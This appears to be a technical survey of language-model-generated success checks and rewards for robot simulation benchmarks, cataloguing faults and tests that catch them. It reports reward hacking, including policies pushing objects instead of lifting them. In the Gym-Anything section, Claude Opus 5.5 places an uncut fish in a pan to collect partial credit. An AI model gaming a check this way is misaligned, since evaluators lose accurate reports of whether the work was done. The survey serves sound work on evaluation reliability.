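*Gen2Sim* (Katara, Xian and Fragkiadaki, 2023) uses generated rewards in a similar way. It creates 3D objects from pictures, has a language model propose tasks and divide them into subtasks, and trains a policy on a generated reward for each subtask in turn. Once training on one subtask stabilizes, the next starts from states near those where the previous one ended.

The prompt includes a worked example for opening a microwave. The reward is the door's joint value minus the distance from the gripper to the handle. The example also returns a success value. Katara (2024), *Scaling up Robot Skill Learning with Generative Simulation*, gives the full condition, which requires the joint value to be within 0.1 of its upper limit. For this microwave, the limits are 0 and 1.

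The two measures can disagree about which of two attempts is better:

| End state | Door value | Gripper to handle | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door not quite open, gripper on the handle | 0.85 | 0 m | 0.85 | False |
| Door fully open, gripper moved away | 1.00 | 0.3 m | 0.70 | True |

A rule like RoboGen's, which keeps the end state with the highest reward, would choose the first row and discard the attempt that opened the door. The success condition judges both attempts correctly because it ignores the gripper. However, it would not catch a misread joint, because it uses the same angle as the reward and also assumes that the upper limit means open. Gen2Sim's description of the microwave lists the two limits but not which one means open, so the model has only the example to go on.

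Katara and colleagues report that the trained policies solve their tasks, and they refer readers to videos. They give no success rate for these policies and no count of faulty rewards, and Katara's later thesis adds neither. Gen2Sim generated hundreds of tasks with rewards, but readers can't estimate from its results how many of those rewards matched their instructions.

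## Yes-or-no success functions written for each task

RoboGen's rewards can rank attempts but have no threshold for success. In several other systems, a language model writes a true-or-false success function for each task. These systems differ in how much of the definition of success people provide, from a full statement in words to only a list of functions that read positions and contacts.

### Scaling Up and Distilling Down: ready-made tests

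In *Scaling Up and Distilling Down*, Ha, Florence and Song (2023) used GPT-3 to collect recordings for 18 tasks they designed, such as posting a package in a mailbox or launching a block into a bin with a toy catapult. The model first divides each task into smaller ones. For the package, these are opening the mailbox, putting the package in, raising the flag and closing the lid. The model then writes a success function for the whole task and for every smaller task.

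The prompt contains the task description, the names of the objects and their parts, and worked examples. The function receives the simulator state before and after an attempt, and can call a few tests that people wrote:

| Test | Returns true if |
|---|---|
| Contact | Two objects or parts touch |
| Activated, deactivated | The joint that holds a part is near its maximum, or near its minimum |
| On top of | The objects touch, and the surface between them is within about 8 degrees of horizontal |
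| Inside | At least 75% of the box that encloses the object overlaps the box that encloses the container |

With these tests available, the generated functions can be very short. This is the one for opening the mailbox lid, without its type labels:

```python
def mailbox_lid_opened(init_state, final_state):
    return check_activated(final_state, "mailbox lid")
```

Whoever prepares the 3D model must make sure that the joint's maximum means open. GPT-3 doesn't interpret angles here, so it can't reverse the meaning of a joint, as GPT-4 did with RoboGen's folding chair. The fixed thresholds can be wrong for a particular object. If the catapult's arm sloped by 10 degrees, a block resting on it would not count as on top of it.

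The worked examples also show whether the robot must close a door it has opened, which many instructions don't specify. To move a sock into a washing machine, the robot must also shut the door afterwards, because it was shut at the start. If the description says the machine is already open, the function checks only whether the sock is inside.

If the success function returns false, the robot tries again with a different grasp or placement, starting from wherever the last attempt left the objects. If it returns true, the robot moves on to the next part of the plan. The result also labels the recording, and the policy learns only from recordings labelled as successes.

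Ha and colleagues measured how often language models wrote a correct success function, using ten samples per task. GPT-3's functions were correct 91.1% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 10.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version, both smaller open models. GPT-3's functions for the four steps of the mailbox task were all correct. These figures do not separate false acceptances from false rejections.

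The success rates in the paper are indirect evidence of how accurate the generated functions are, because people wrote the functions for the final tests. The policy trained on the recordings that the generated functions accepted succeeded in 67.0% of attempts on average, about twice the 33.8% of the system that collected the recordings. If the generated functions had accepted many failures, the policy would probably have learned from those failures and done worse on the final tests.

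### ARCHIE: a success condition in words

*Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) presents ARCHIE, which needs a person to describe the task and say, usually with exact distances, when it counts as solved and when it counts as failed. GPT-4 then writes the reward function, success check and failure check together and doesn't revise them later. The prompt includes the code and documentation of functions that return the positions of objects and grippers and report which fingers are touching an object. A person or an automatic camera-based method, not GPT-4, sets up the scene.

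When the check returns true, the attempt ends and the robot receives a final reward of

10 × *T* × max(*b*, 1),

where *T* is the maximum number of steps, here 1,000, and *b* is the sum of the positive reward terms at that moment. The final reward is therefore at least 10,000. If the positive terms are never larger earlier in the attempt, it is also at least ten times everything the robot has earned on the way. This prevents the robot from collecting small rewards indefinitely without finishing the task, but it also gives the robot a very strong incentive to exploit any mistake in the check.

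Turcato and colleagues print the generated code for ten tasks. In one, the instruction is to grasp a cube with both fingers and lift it, but the person's success condition mentions only that the cube rises by 5 cm. The check tests only the height because the person left the grasp out of the condition, which GPT-4 coded correctly.

The check for lowering a vial into a centrifuge has a mistake of GPT-4's own. The vial must be at a height of 8 cm or less with both fingers still touching it. The attempt fails if either finger loses contact or the vial moves more than 4 cm sideways. With shorter names, the printed check is:

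```python
low_enough = vial_height <= 0.08
failed = not failure_check()     # failure_check() is True after a failure
solved = low_enough and not failed
```

The first `not` gives `failed` the opposite of its intended value, so the check accepts an attempt only if it has failed:

| State of the vial | `failure_check()` | `failed` | Check returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low enough, both fingers touching it | False | True | False |
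| Low enough, a finger has let go | True | False | True |
| Too high, both fingers touching it | False | True | False |

A robot trained with this check would learn to lower the vial and then let go. On video, that would look like a sensible way to put a vial in a centrifuge, so a person watching might not notice the mistake.

Another of the ten checks keeps a record of past steps, unlike RoboGen's reward for knocking on a door. When the robot hands a box from its left gripper to its right, the left fingers must stay off the box for 50 steps, which the code counts. But the code doesn't reset the count if the left gripper touches the box again, so two separate periods of 25 steps would also pass.

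Policies trained with ARCHIE reached high success rates on most of the tasks. Turcato and colleagues describe no separate measure of success, so these rates seem to come from the generated checks and can't show whether those checks are right. If the robot was trained with the centrifuge check printed in the paper, a high success rate on that task would mean the robot often let go of the vial.

### OMNI-EPIC: the world and its check together

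Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, leave nearly all of the definition to the model. Their system invents an open-ended series of tasks for a simulated robot modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, which can drive, turn and jump. The model is first prompted to describe a task, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A second prompt has it turn the description into Python code for the PyBullet physics simulator. This code builds the world, sets the starting state, moves the platforms and calculates the reward. The second prompt also asks for a function called `get_success`. Because the model writes the code for the world, its check can presumably read anything the code tracks, such as the position of a platform.

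If the code produces an error, the model gets up to five chances to repair it. A policy then trains on the reward, and `get_success` checks whether it completes the task. If it does, the task joins an archive of learned tasks, which the model uses as examples when it invents new ones. Training on a similar task can also start from the learned policy. If the policy fails, the task goes back to the model, which may change the reward or simplify the world. After a fixed number of failures, the task enters the archive as failed.

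Faldor and colleagues argue that a separate success check is less vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a robot collects reward without doing the task, because the check does not affect how the robot learns. For the task "run forward", the reward might depend on speed and natural leg movements, while the check only tests whether the robot has passed a certain point. This is an advantage over RoboGen, but the check still affects which version of a task is kept. If a revision also made the check too lenient, the task would pass and the revisions would stop.

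In a study to evaluate the checks, 50 people's judgments agreed with the generated checks 72.7% of the time. This is direct evidence about whether the checks are right, but some of the disagreements may be the people's mistakes, and the figure doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

Two other results provide little evidence about the checks. In the training run that the paper illustrates, robots learned 16 tasks and failed at six, but these counts depend on the checks themselves. A longer run of 200 rounds, which shows how varied the tasks can be, involved no robot training. Faldor and colleagues assumed there that every task could be completed, so they never used `get_success` to judge a robot.

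They also tried a vision-language judge, giving it the task description, the code and one image per second of the attempt. In preliminary tests, they found such judges too inaccurate, but they expected the models to improve.

### AnyTask: the check comes first

In *AnyTask* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a person supplies a broad type of task, such as pick-and-place, and a description of the robot and its workspace. A language model then proposes specific tasks with objects from a database, such as placing marbles next to a skillet lid. For each task, it writes five functions, beginning with the success check. The other four place the objects at the start, choose which parts of the simulator state a policy can use, calculate a reward, and perform the task as a scripted demonstrator. The model uses the success check as a guide when writing these four, to keep all five consistent.

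To write the check, the model is given the task description, the list of objects, the robot's reach and precision, the limits of the workspace, and the directions of the axes. Its code can call human-written functions that return an object's position now, one step earlier or at the start of the attempt, the state and limits of a joint, and whether the robot is grasping something. Another function returns the direction in which a joint operates, which could prevent some of the reversals seen in RoboGen. Unlike GPT-3 in Ha and colleagues' system, the model has no ready-made test for "inside" or "on top of", so it has to set the distance thresholds itself.

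The model must also rewrite the task description to match its check. In the marbles task, the new description adds that the robot must have released the marbles, and that they must be within 15 cm of the lid and differ from it in height by less than 10 cm. An example in the prompt changes "pick up an apple" to lifting the apple by half the robot's reach, which the code sets at 40 cm.

This makes vague instructions precise, but the rewritten instruction is no longer an independent standard for judging the check. A robot that lifts the apple 30 cm has followed the original instruction, yet it fails both the check and the rewritten instruction. If the model sets an unreasonable threshold, comparing the check with the rewritten instruction will not reveal it.

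### Pushing instead of picking

AnyTask produces some of its demonstrations with an extended version of Eureka's reward search, which trains policies on generated rewards and revises the rewards. In pick-and-place tasks, these policies exploited the reward by pushing objects instead of picking them up.

The printed check for the marbles would accept this behaviour because it tests the distance to the lid, the difference in height, and whether the robot has let go, but not whether the marbles ever left the table. Gong and colleagues count a task as solved if an agent succeeds in more than 10% of attempts. By this standard, the reward search solved 73% of pick-and-place tasks, though some of those successes may have been pushes.

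In their printed code for stacking a softball on a clamp, the model makes an error when it bases a reward on the success check. The check requires the centre of the ball to be less than 5 cm from the centre of the clamp horizontally and more than 3 cm above it. One term in the reward uses the 5 cm limit as a target, so it is largest when the ball is exactly 5 cm off centre. A bonus of 10,000 for meeting both conditions far outweighs this error.

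A more serious problem is that neither function requires the robot to let go of the ball or limits its height. A ball held 30 cm above the clamp counts as stacked. The reward also includes 100 points per step for holding the ball, so a robot can earn more by holding it there than by putting it down.

AnyTask can also train a grasping skill with a generated success check as its only reward, and *SEES* (2026) uses its generated checks both as rewards and to test starting states. The RAI Institute, where Gong and colleagues developed AnyTask, considers such checks significantly more reliable than generated rewards that score every step, though it gives no figures. A check avoids badly weighted reward terms, but if the check for a pick-and-place task accepts pushing, training on it alone can still teach the robot to push.

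### A visual judge compares its verdict with the check

AnyTask's scripted demonstrators often fail at first because the model gives the gripper an inaccurate position or angle. The system therefore runs several attempts in parallel and gives a vision-language judge images and a text log of each one. For each attempt, the judge outputs a success verdict, a confidence level and a description of what went wrong, which the system uses to revise the demonstrator.

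Gong and colleagues also compare the judge's verdicts with those of the generated check, which examines only the first and last states of the attempt. This limits the check on some tasks, such as lifting a strawberry by about 10 cm and holding it steady for a few seconds. The check can't distinguish a robot that held the strawberry for five seconds from one that had only just lifted it. A judge given images from the whole attempt has a better chance of distinguishing them.

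According to the RAI Institute, the judge also examines whether the success check correctly identifies successes and failures, and the language model then revises the code. The process repeats a fixed number of times, so it can end while the judge and the check still disagree. Gong and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed, which would have been useful evidence about the checks. They report that revision improved the success rate in 86.4% of tasks, but this mostly shows that the demonstrators got better at passing their checks.

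### Which AnyTask results bear on the check

To find out how often the generated code ran, Gong and colleagues had several models write code for the same set of objects. They ran the success check, the function that places the objects and the function that selects the state for a policy:

| Model | All three ran | Error in placing objects | Error in success check | Error in selecting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
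| o1-mini | 64% | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 16% | 8% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 84% | 12% | 0% | 4% |
| o3-mini, improved prompt | 96% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The paper gives the number of tasks as 20, but all of these percentages are multiples of 4, which would fit 25 tasks better. The table shows only whether the code ran. With o3-mini, no success check caused an error, but the softball check would also run without error, even though it accepts a ball in mid-air.

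By the 10% standard, AnyTask's methods together solved 90% of lifting tasks, 87% of pick-and-place tasks, 70% of pushing tasks, 54% of stacking tasks and 33% of drawer tasks. A robot could therefore satisfy many of the checks at least occasionally, but these figures do not show whether satisfying a check meant following the instruction.

The tests on a real robot provide some independent evidence about the checks, since a generated check can't read the exact state of the real world. Gong and colleagues trained one policy for each of eight tasks, using 1,000 scripted demonstrations per task, and tested each policy 30 times, with an average success rate of 44%. The system keeps only demonstrations that succeed in simulation, so at least some of the recordings that passed the checks for these tasks must have been useful.

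However, the 44% figure doesn't measure how accurate the checks are, because many of the failures could have come from noisy cameras or differences between simulated and real physics. A good scripted demonstrator can produce useful recordings even if its check would accept bad ones. Eight tasks is also a small sample compared with the more than 400 in AnyTask's simulation experiments.

### Keeping the check separate from the solution

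In AnyTask, the model is given the success check when it writes the scripted demonstrator and is instructed to make the two match, so the demonstrator does not test the check independently. *SciHorizon-eLab* (2026), a system that turns written laboratory protocols into robot tasks, avoids this by using two separately prompted agents. One writes the program that carries out the protocol, and the other writes the success conditions without access to that program, using a library of tests for positions, device states and timing. Both agents work from the same interpretation of the protocol, though, so a mistake in that interpretation could still affect both.

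In *RoboUniverse-10K*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 10,807 simulated tasks from videos of real robots. For each video, a coding agent writes the instruction, the scene, a program that performs the task, and the success check. A second agent then looks for errors in the check by testing it on failed attempts and alternative ways of doing the task. In particular, it looks for checks that accept objects passing through each other, objects jumping from place to place, or success that lasts only a moment. If it finds a problem, the first agent must revise the task.

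The models that attempt these tasks do not have access to the check. They receive the instruction, camera images and readings from the robot's joints, and write code to control the robot. They get one attempt, with no score during it. On 500 test tasks that experts had also verified, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 85.8%.

This success rate is better evidence about the checks than the success of GenSim's demonstrator, because GPT-6.2 Astra had to work out what to do from the instruction and the images, while the demonstrator reads its targets from the same list as the score. If a check had required the opposite of its instruction, as in the reversed drawer example, a model that followed the instruction would have failed, so such contradictions are unlikely in most of the 500 tasks. But the rate doesn't show how often the checks accept bad attempts, and the experts did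 not verify the 10,307 training tasks.

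## How a check can pass when the task has not been done

Most false acceptances have a simple cause: a missing condition, a threshold that is too large, or a line that reads the wrong quantity. The table lists seven such faults, each with an invented line of code. Lengths are in metres and angles in radians.

| Fault | Instruction | Faulty condition | What the check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already true at the start | Close the drawer | `drawer < 0.05` | A drawer that starts 3 cm open |
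| Threshold too loose for the object's size | Put the spoon in the mug | `distance(spoon, mug) < 0.10` | A spoon on the table beside a mug 8 cm wide |
| Wrong sign or range for a joint | Close the microwave | `door < 0.01` | Every position of a door that swings from 0 to −1.57 |
| True for an instant | Put the book on the shelf | `abs(book.z - 1.20) < 0.02` | A book that falls past the shelf |
| Object still in the gripper | Put the block on the plate | `above(block, plate)` | A block that the robot is holding over the plate |
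| Only part of the instruction tested | Put the bowl in the drawer and close it | `inside(bowl, drawer)` | A bowl in an open drawer |
| Stand-in quantity tested | Put the box on the shelf | `box.z > 1.15` | A box that the robot is holding up in front of the shelf |

A sign error can also make a check impossible to satisfy. If the instruction is to open the same microwave, the check `door > 1.4` will never return true. A reversed joint can reward the opposite of the instruction, as in RoboGen's folding-chair task.

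The result for the falling book depends on how often the check runs. A book dropped from 30 cm above the shelf passes the shelf at about 2.4 m/s and spends 16 milliseconds in the 4 cm band that the check accepts. A check that runs every 50 milliseconds would find the book in that band about one time in three. According to *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), a test of general-purpose AI models on ten LIBERO tasks, LIBERO runs its check after every control step and ends the episode at the first success, so finding the book in the band once is enough to pass.

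### A drawer that starts almost shut

Suppose a robot is told to "close the drawer", the drawer starts 3 cm open, and the check counts anything under 5 cm as closed. The check passes before the robot moves, so a policy that does nothing scores 100%. If the drawer can slide out 40 cm, the limit may have looked strict to whoever chose it, since 5 cm is only an eighth of that distance.

The same threshold causes a different fault if the instruction is "put the bowl in the drawer and close it". The check is now false at the start because the bowl is on the table. The robot has to pull the drawer out, put the bowl in and push the drawer back, but the check passes even if the robot leaves the drawer 4.9 cm open. The condition for a closed drawer was already true at the start, but someone would notice this only by evaluating the two conditions separately.

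The fault is also harder to see when the starting state varies. If the drawer starts anywhere between 0 and 40 cm open with equal probability, one start in eight already passes the check for "close the drawer". A policy that does nothing then scores 12.5%, which looks like a weak policy that sometimes works. A test with one random starting state would miss the fault 87.5% of the time, compared with about 7% for 20 starting states (0.875²⁰) and about 0.1% for 50.

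Lowering the threshold to 1 cm solves the problem for the fixed 3 cm start but not for the random start, because some drawers then start less than 1 cm open. The task code has to start the drawer further out, or the system has to discard starting states that already pass the check, as SEES does.

### The same faults in checks that people wrote

People make these mistakes too. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited seven simulated benchmarks: RoboTwin, RoboCasa, RoboDojo, VLABench, LIBERO and two LIBERO variants. The researchers had noticed that sped-up versions of a policy, which only approximate its calculations, sometimes scored higher than the original. To find out why, they plotted object paths against the region each check accepts, and watched videos where a plot looked suspicious. They found 22 bugs and four design limitations. Nine of the bugs were mismatches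 between the instruction, the check and the demonstrations, six were faulty prompts or starting states, and seven made results hard to reproduce.

In one RoboCasa task, the robot has to move drinkware from one counter to another, but the code sometimes chose the same counter for both, so the task was already complete at the start. When Chen and colleagues excluded these starts, the success rate of π0.5, a widely used policy, fell from 20% to 0%.

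One RoboTwin task is to pick up bottles and drop them in a bin. A sped-up policy knocked a bottle off the table without grasping it, the bottle rolled into the accepted region, and the check returned true. Chen and colleagues then required the gripper to have been above the bin in the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered. The sped-up policy's success rate fell from 28% to 22%, while the original policy's stayed at 24%. A VLABench check for taking a drink out of a fridge passed when the robot dropped the carton on the way out. A stricter check lowered one sped-up policy's success rate from 19% to 9%.

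Some of these errors come at least partly from language models, which wrote or reworded the instructions in RoboTwin, VLABench and one of the LIBERO variants. For example, some RoboTwin instructions tell the robot to pick up bread with both arms, but the demonstrations use one arm and the check tests only where the bread ends up.

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for faults more systematically in 142 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. A language model compared each instruction with the code of its hand-written check and predicted states that the check would misjudge. The model then built those states in the simulator and ran the unmodified check. A second model, which could not see the code, judged images of the result. This process found 61 faults in 49 of the tasks (40 false acceptances and 21 false rejections), and two people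 confirmed every one.

| Cause | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A required condition is missing | 17 | A bottle lifted 3 cm counts as shaken |
| The check reads a stand-in quantity | 16 | A mouse held 21 cm above its stand counts as placed |
| The check adds a requirement | 15 | A figure 8 fails because it is the other way up |
| The accepted region is too large | 10 | A straw across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
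| The condition holds only briefly | 3 | A stack of three blocks passes, then starts to fall within 60 milliseconds |

The mouse passes because the check reads the last command sent to the gripper, not the position of its fingers. When the robot sends the command to open, the check returns true at the next physics step, before the fingers have moved. In ten RoboTwin tasks, the check passed while the object was still in the gripper. When Song and colleagues let these ten simulations continue with the gripper opening, the object ended up in the right place every time. The fault is therefore harmless if the policy is about to let go, but the check also passes a policy that would never finish the release.

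Even established checks can need correction. *LIBERO*, a benchmark in use since 2023, has a containment test that decides whether one object is inside another. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the benchmark and adds several new tests. According to Li and colleagues, one of them rejects cases that the original containment test wrongly accepted.

### Checks that reject finished work

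A check can also fail when the task has been done, often because it includes a requirement that the instruction doesn't mention. In RoboTwin, π0.5 put a stapler on a mat as instructed but failed the check because the stapler was turned by 5 degrees. Another RoboTwin check required the toes of shoes to point a certain way, although the instruction was only to place the shoes on the mat. When Chen and colleagues removed this requirement, π0.5's success rate rose from 65% to 74%.

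A threshold can also be too strict. In a LIBERO task with two mugs, each mug must touch its plate and have its centre less than 30 mm from the plate's centre. *SPECOLA* (2026) presents a tool that measures how far each rollout is from the threshold, and reports mugs that looked correctly placed but failed this test. Counting them as successes raised π0.5's success rate from 90% to 100%. In RoboTwin, a cup can stand on its coaster with the arm well clear and still fail the check, because the last gripper command was 0.7 and it must be above 0.8.

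Some checks test the wrong object or the opposite outcome. *OpenRUA* (2026), which describes AI agents that control robots by writing code, attributes nine failed LIBERO episodes to a check that tested the wrong moka pot when the instruction named the left one. In LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO, the program took some instructions from out-of-date file names, so the robot was told to turn on the stove when the check required it to be off. Correcting the source of the instructions raised π0.5's success rate on one group of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%.

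The starting state can also make a check impossible to satisfy. In some LIBERO-PRO scenes, the program loaded object positions saved for a different room, so the objects fell from mid-air and bounced off the table. But repeated failure is weak evidence that a check is impossible. *Skeptic* (2026), a study of how AI agents diagnose their own failures on LIBERO tasks, lists several false claims of impossibility. An agent gave up on one task because it concluded that no robot could centre the object accurately enough to pass the check, and on another because it thought the required resting position was unreachable. Later programs succeeded at both tasks in 100% of test attempts.

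### Code that runs without reaching the goal

Some systems for generating training data have no success condition and accept any program that finishes without an error. Liu, Wang and Ye (2026) call the resulting false acceptances "silent failures" in *V-CAGE*. For example, the arm may press a switch that doesn't move, or the gripper may drop an object and continue to the destination empty, and the program will still finish without an error.

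One system divides a long task into subtasks and takes an image after each one. Google's Gemini 3, a vision-language model acting as the judge, compares the image with the description of the subtask. If it finds a failure, the system abandons the whole attempt and starts again, so a recording enters the training data only if every subtask passes.

Liu, Wang and Ye compared this system with a version that counted any error-free run as a success. Over 35 tasks, policies trained on the full system's recordings succeeded in 64.58% of attempts, compared with 46.86% for policies trained on the other version's recordings. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the judge, because the full system also placed objects more carefully to avoid collisions.

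A later version of *V-CAGE* extends the criticism to systems that test coordinates, including GenSim and RoboGen. GenSim requires more than an error-free run, since its demonstrator must also collect the full reward. But a coordinate test can still miss what an image would show, such as the mouse in mid-air.

### Five cheap tests

Several of these faults are easy to find without training a policy. The first test is to run the check immediately after the scene resets, for many starting states. The second is to let the simulation run for a full episode while the robot does nothing. This also finds tasks that complete themselves, for example because a ball rolls into its target or a spring-loaded drawer slides shut. The third is to move the robot at random. It will rarely pick anything up, but it may knock a bottle into a bin.

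The fourth test is to require the condition to hold for several steps in a row. Song and colleagues required one second in their repaired checks. Only three of their 61 faults were of the momentary kind, but these had a much larger effect in real rollouts. When they used the repaired checks to judge five policies on RoboTwin again, they overturned 175 successes, 50 of which had not lasted, such as when a phone tipped over soon after the robot put it on its stand. The requirement suits lasting results but not brief events. A robot touches a bell only for a moment when ringing it, so a check that required a full second of contact would reject a successful attempt.

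The fifth test is to set up known failures and confirm that the check rejects each one. The most useful failures are near misses, which satisfy every part of the instruction except one. For the bowl and drawer task, these could be a bowl in an open drawer, a closed drawer with the bowl still on the table, and a bowl in a drawer left 4 cm open.

The table shows which faults each test is likely to find, assuming that the list of known failures includes the relevant one.

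| Fault | At reset | No action | Random actions | Hold for a second | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already true at the start | Finds | Finds | Finds | Misses | Finds |
| Threshold too loose | Misses | Misses | Sometimes | Misses | Finds |
| Joint condition that is always true | Finds | Finds | Finds | Misses | Finds |
| Joint reversed in both task code and check | Misses | Misses | Sometimes | Misses | Depends on who sets them up |
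| True for an instant | Misses | If objects fall at the start | Sometimes | Finds | Only if they include movement |
| Object still in the gripper | Misses | Misses | Rarely | Misses | Finds |
| Only part of the instruction tested | Misses | Misses | Sometimes | Misses | Finds |
| Stand-in quantity tested | Misses | Misses | Sometimes | Misses | Finds |
| Finished work rejected | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

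The reversed joint is difficult to test for because the same misreading can affect the test. If a language model misreads 0 as open, it will set the joint to 0 to create its "open drawer" failure. The drawer will actually be shut, but the check will reject it because it also treats 0 as open.

*Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating checks, examined the official checks for 146 tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents make changes to a database. It found 57 weak checks. In 24 of them, an agent that did nothing passed the comparison of database states. The other 33 rejected that agent but accepted a result that was nearly correct. Testing only with an agent that does nothing would therefore have found fewer than half of the weak checks. The proportion could be quite different for robot tasks, whose checks depend on distances and contacts.

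None of the five tests can detect a false rejection, because that requires known successes, including several different ways of doing the task. RoboTwin 2.0 keeps a starting state for its evaluations only if the scripted demonstrator passes the check from there, which shows only that the check accepts the demonstrator's way. The demonstrator always turns the shoe in the direction the check requires, so it could not have revealed the unstated condition.

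### Gym-Anything for Robotics

*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) includes tests of this kind in its task-generation process. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 write each simulation, including much of its physics, and then the tasks and their checks. The process produced 25 simulations of work such as welding, pouring wine and folding laundry, with 200 tasks in total.

The checks are deterministic, so the same physical states always produce the same verdict. They don't use a vision-language judge. In one task, the robot must pour 135 to 165 ml of wine into a glass without spilling or leaving drips on the bottle, stand the bottle back on its coaster and leave the glass upright. Each check also returns a reward between 0 and 1, which gives partial credit for unfinished work.

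Four separate agents audit each simulation over three rounds, and the agent that built it repairs the defects they find. One of the auditors tries to break the simulation using only commands that the robot is allowed to send. It found a real defect in about three quarters of the 25 simulations. In the football simulation, a ball pushed into the turf shot out at high speed. In another, lowering a bowl past the edge of a counter left its sauce floating in the air.

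These defects were in the physics, so the three-quarters figure is not an error rate for the checks. The defects can still cause a check to pass wrongly, because even a correct check for a goal would pass if the faulty turf threw the ball into the net.

Six other agents audit each task for up to three rounds. They run the check on constructed states, such as an untouched scene or a half-finished task, and Aggarwal and Welleck report that the agents often found several problems in a single check. In a barcode-scanning task, most of the conditions tested only for mistakes, so a robot that left the shelf alone scored higher than one that had scanned part of it. A football check rejected real goals just inside the post. A labelling check failed finished work if the part had moved more than 50 mm, a limit that was not in the instruction.

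In a later fish-filleting task, the robot has to cut the fillets from a fish and put the remaining frame in a separate pan. Claude Opus 5.5, this time controlling the robot, expected the check to test only the position of the frame, so it put the whole uncut fish in the pan to try to get partial credit. Such a check would have rewarded this, but the actual check also measured the fillet meat in the pan and gave no reward.

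There is less evidence that the checks accept finished work. The auditors accept demonstrations that each necessary action is physically possible, without requiring anyone to complete a task from start to finish. These demonstrations may use artificial forces, such as one that pulls the cap off a marker. Aggarwal and Welleck tested three leading AI models on 25 of the hardest tasks, and none completed any. Those failures could all be genuine, but they don't show whether the 25 checks would accept a robot that did the work correctly. On 25 easier tasks, at least one model passed 11 of the checks.

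## How often generated checks are wrong

The most direct measurement of generated checks comes from *SEES*, a system that finds the steps at which a household robot most often fails and practises them in simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote success checks for 18 of RoboCasa365's short tasks. The researchers ran these checks and the benchmark's official ones on 900 rollouts by GR00T N1.5, a robot policy from NVIDIA. The two sets of checks gave the same final result on 95.9% of the rollouts.

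### Eighteen tasks with two checks each

For each task, a script gives GPT-5.6 Sol the instruction, the names of the relevant objects and fixtures, and documentation for the simulator functions that report their states. The model combines these functions into a check. For example, it checks for a grasp by calling the simulator's built-in grasp test.

The researchers compared the two checks at every step of every rollout. In the table, a frame is the simulator state at one step, and each figure is an average over the 18 tasks.

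| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frame accuracy | Share of all frames on which the two checks agree | 97.8% |
| Recall | Share of the frames accepted by the official check that the generated check also accepts | 96.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the recall and the corresponding share for frames that the official check rejects | 98.2% |
| Episode agreement | Share of rollouts with the same final verdict | 95.9% |

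The checks agreed on all 50 rollouts in 13 of the 18 tasks. Overall agreement was 95.9%, so the checks disagreed on 37 of the 900 rollouts, all in the other five tasks. That is about 15% of the 250 rollouts in those five tasks, and at least one task had eight or more disagreements.

If both averages cover the same tasks, the recall and balanced accuracy also imply that false rejections were more common than false acceptances. The generated checks would have rejected 2 × 98.2 − 96.4 = 100.0% of the frames that the official checks rejected. Allowing for rounding, they would have wrongly accepted at most about 0.15% of those frames. This treats the official verdicts as correct.

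Nearly all the disagreements over frames were therefore false rejections. The same is probably true of the 37 rollouts, though the frame figures don't prove it, because a few wrongly accepted frames are enough for a failed rollout to be counted as a success. If all 37 were false rejections, and GR00T N1.5 succeeded at the 47.2% rate that *SEES* reports for it on these tasks, the generated checks rejected about 9% of the successful rollouts.

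### Two safeguards in SEES

A rollout counted as a success only after a check returned true for three steps in a row. SEES applies the same rule in training, where the robot receives a reward of 1 at the first confirmed success and 0 at every other step. Each step lasts 50 milliseconds, so the book in Section 5 that falls past a shelf would no longer pass, because it could satisfy the check for one step at most. A stack of blocks that stood for a quarter of a second before toppling could still pass.

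As a second safeguard, SEES discards starting states that already pass the generated check. It records the simulator state just before the robot attempts a step of a longer activity, later restores that state for practice, and runs the check on the restored state.

This removes bad starting states but doesn't fix a bad check. With the 5 cm drawer threshold from Section 5, a robot that started with the drawer wide open could still earn the reward without shutting it.

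*SEES* doesn't report how many states it discarded, and no other study seems to have measured how often generated robot checks are trivially satisfiable. Even a count of discarded states would give only a rough estimate, because some of them may have passed their checks correctly. For example, a drawer that is already shut should pass a check for a closed drawer.

### Faults in the official checks

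Song and colleagues found 18 faults in RoboCasa365's official checks, 17 of which caused failed attempts to be counted as successes. Under their repaired checks, 5.8% of one GR00T N1.5 policy's successes became failures.

When an official check accepts a rollout and the generated check rejects it, the generated check may be right, so some of the apparent false rejections may not be errors. But if both checks are too lenient in the same way, the comparison counts their shared mistake as agreement. A person could review the apparent false rejections by watching 37 short videos, but finding shared mistakes would require watching rollouts that both checks accepted.

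### Why invented tasks may be harder

SEES's result may not apply to systems such as RoboGen or OMNI-EPIC, where a model also invents the task. In SEES, people chose the 18 tasks and wrote the task code, so one model could not introduce the same error into both the task code and the check. The tasks are also short, and a check for turning on a tap needs far fewer conditions than one for preparing a meal.

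With the documented functions, the model also has fewer decisions to make. AnyTask's model, for example, had to set distance thresholds itself. RoboCasa365's official checks are public, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen them or similar code during training, and some of the agreement could come from memory.

How often a check is wrong also depends on the policy being tested. GR00T N1.5 had not trained on the generated checks when it produced the 900 rollouts. Training can amplify false acceptances, so a fault that never appears in 50 ordinary rollouts could become common in rollouts from a policy trained on the check.

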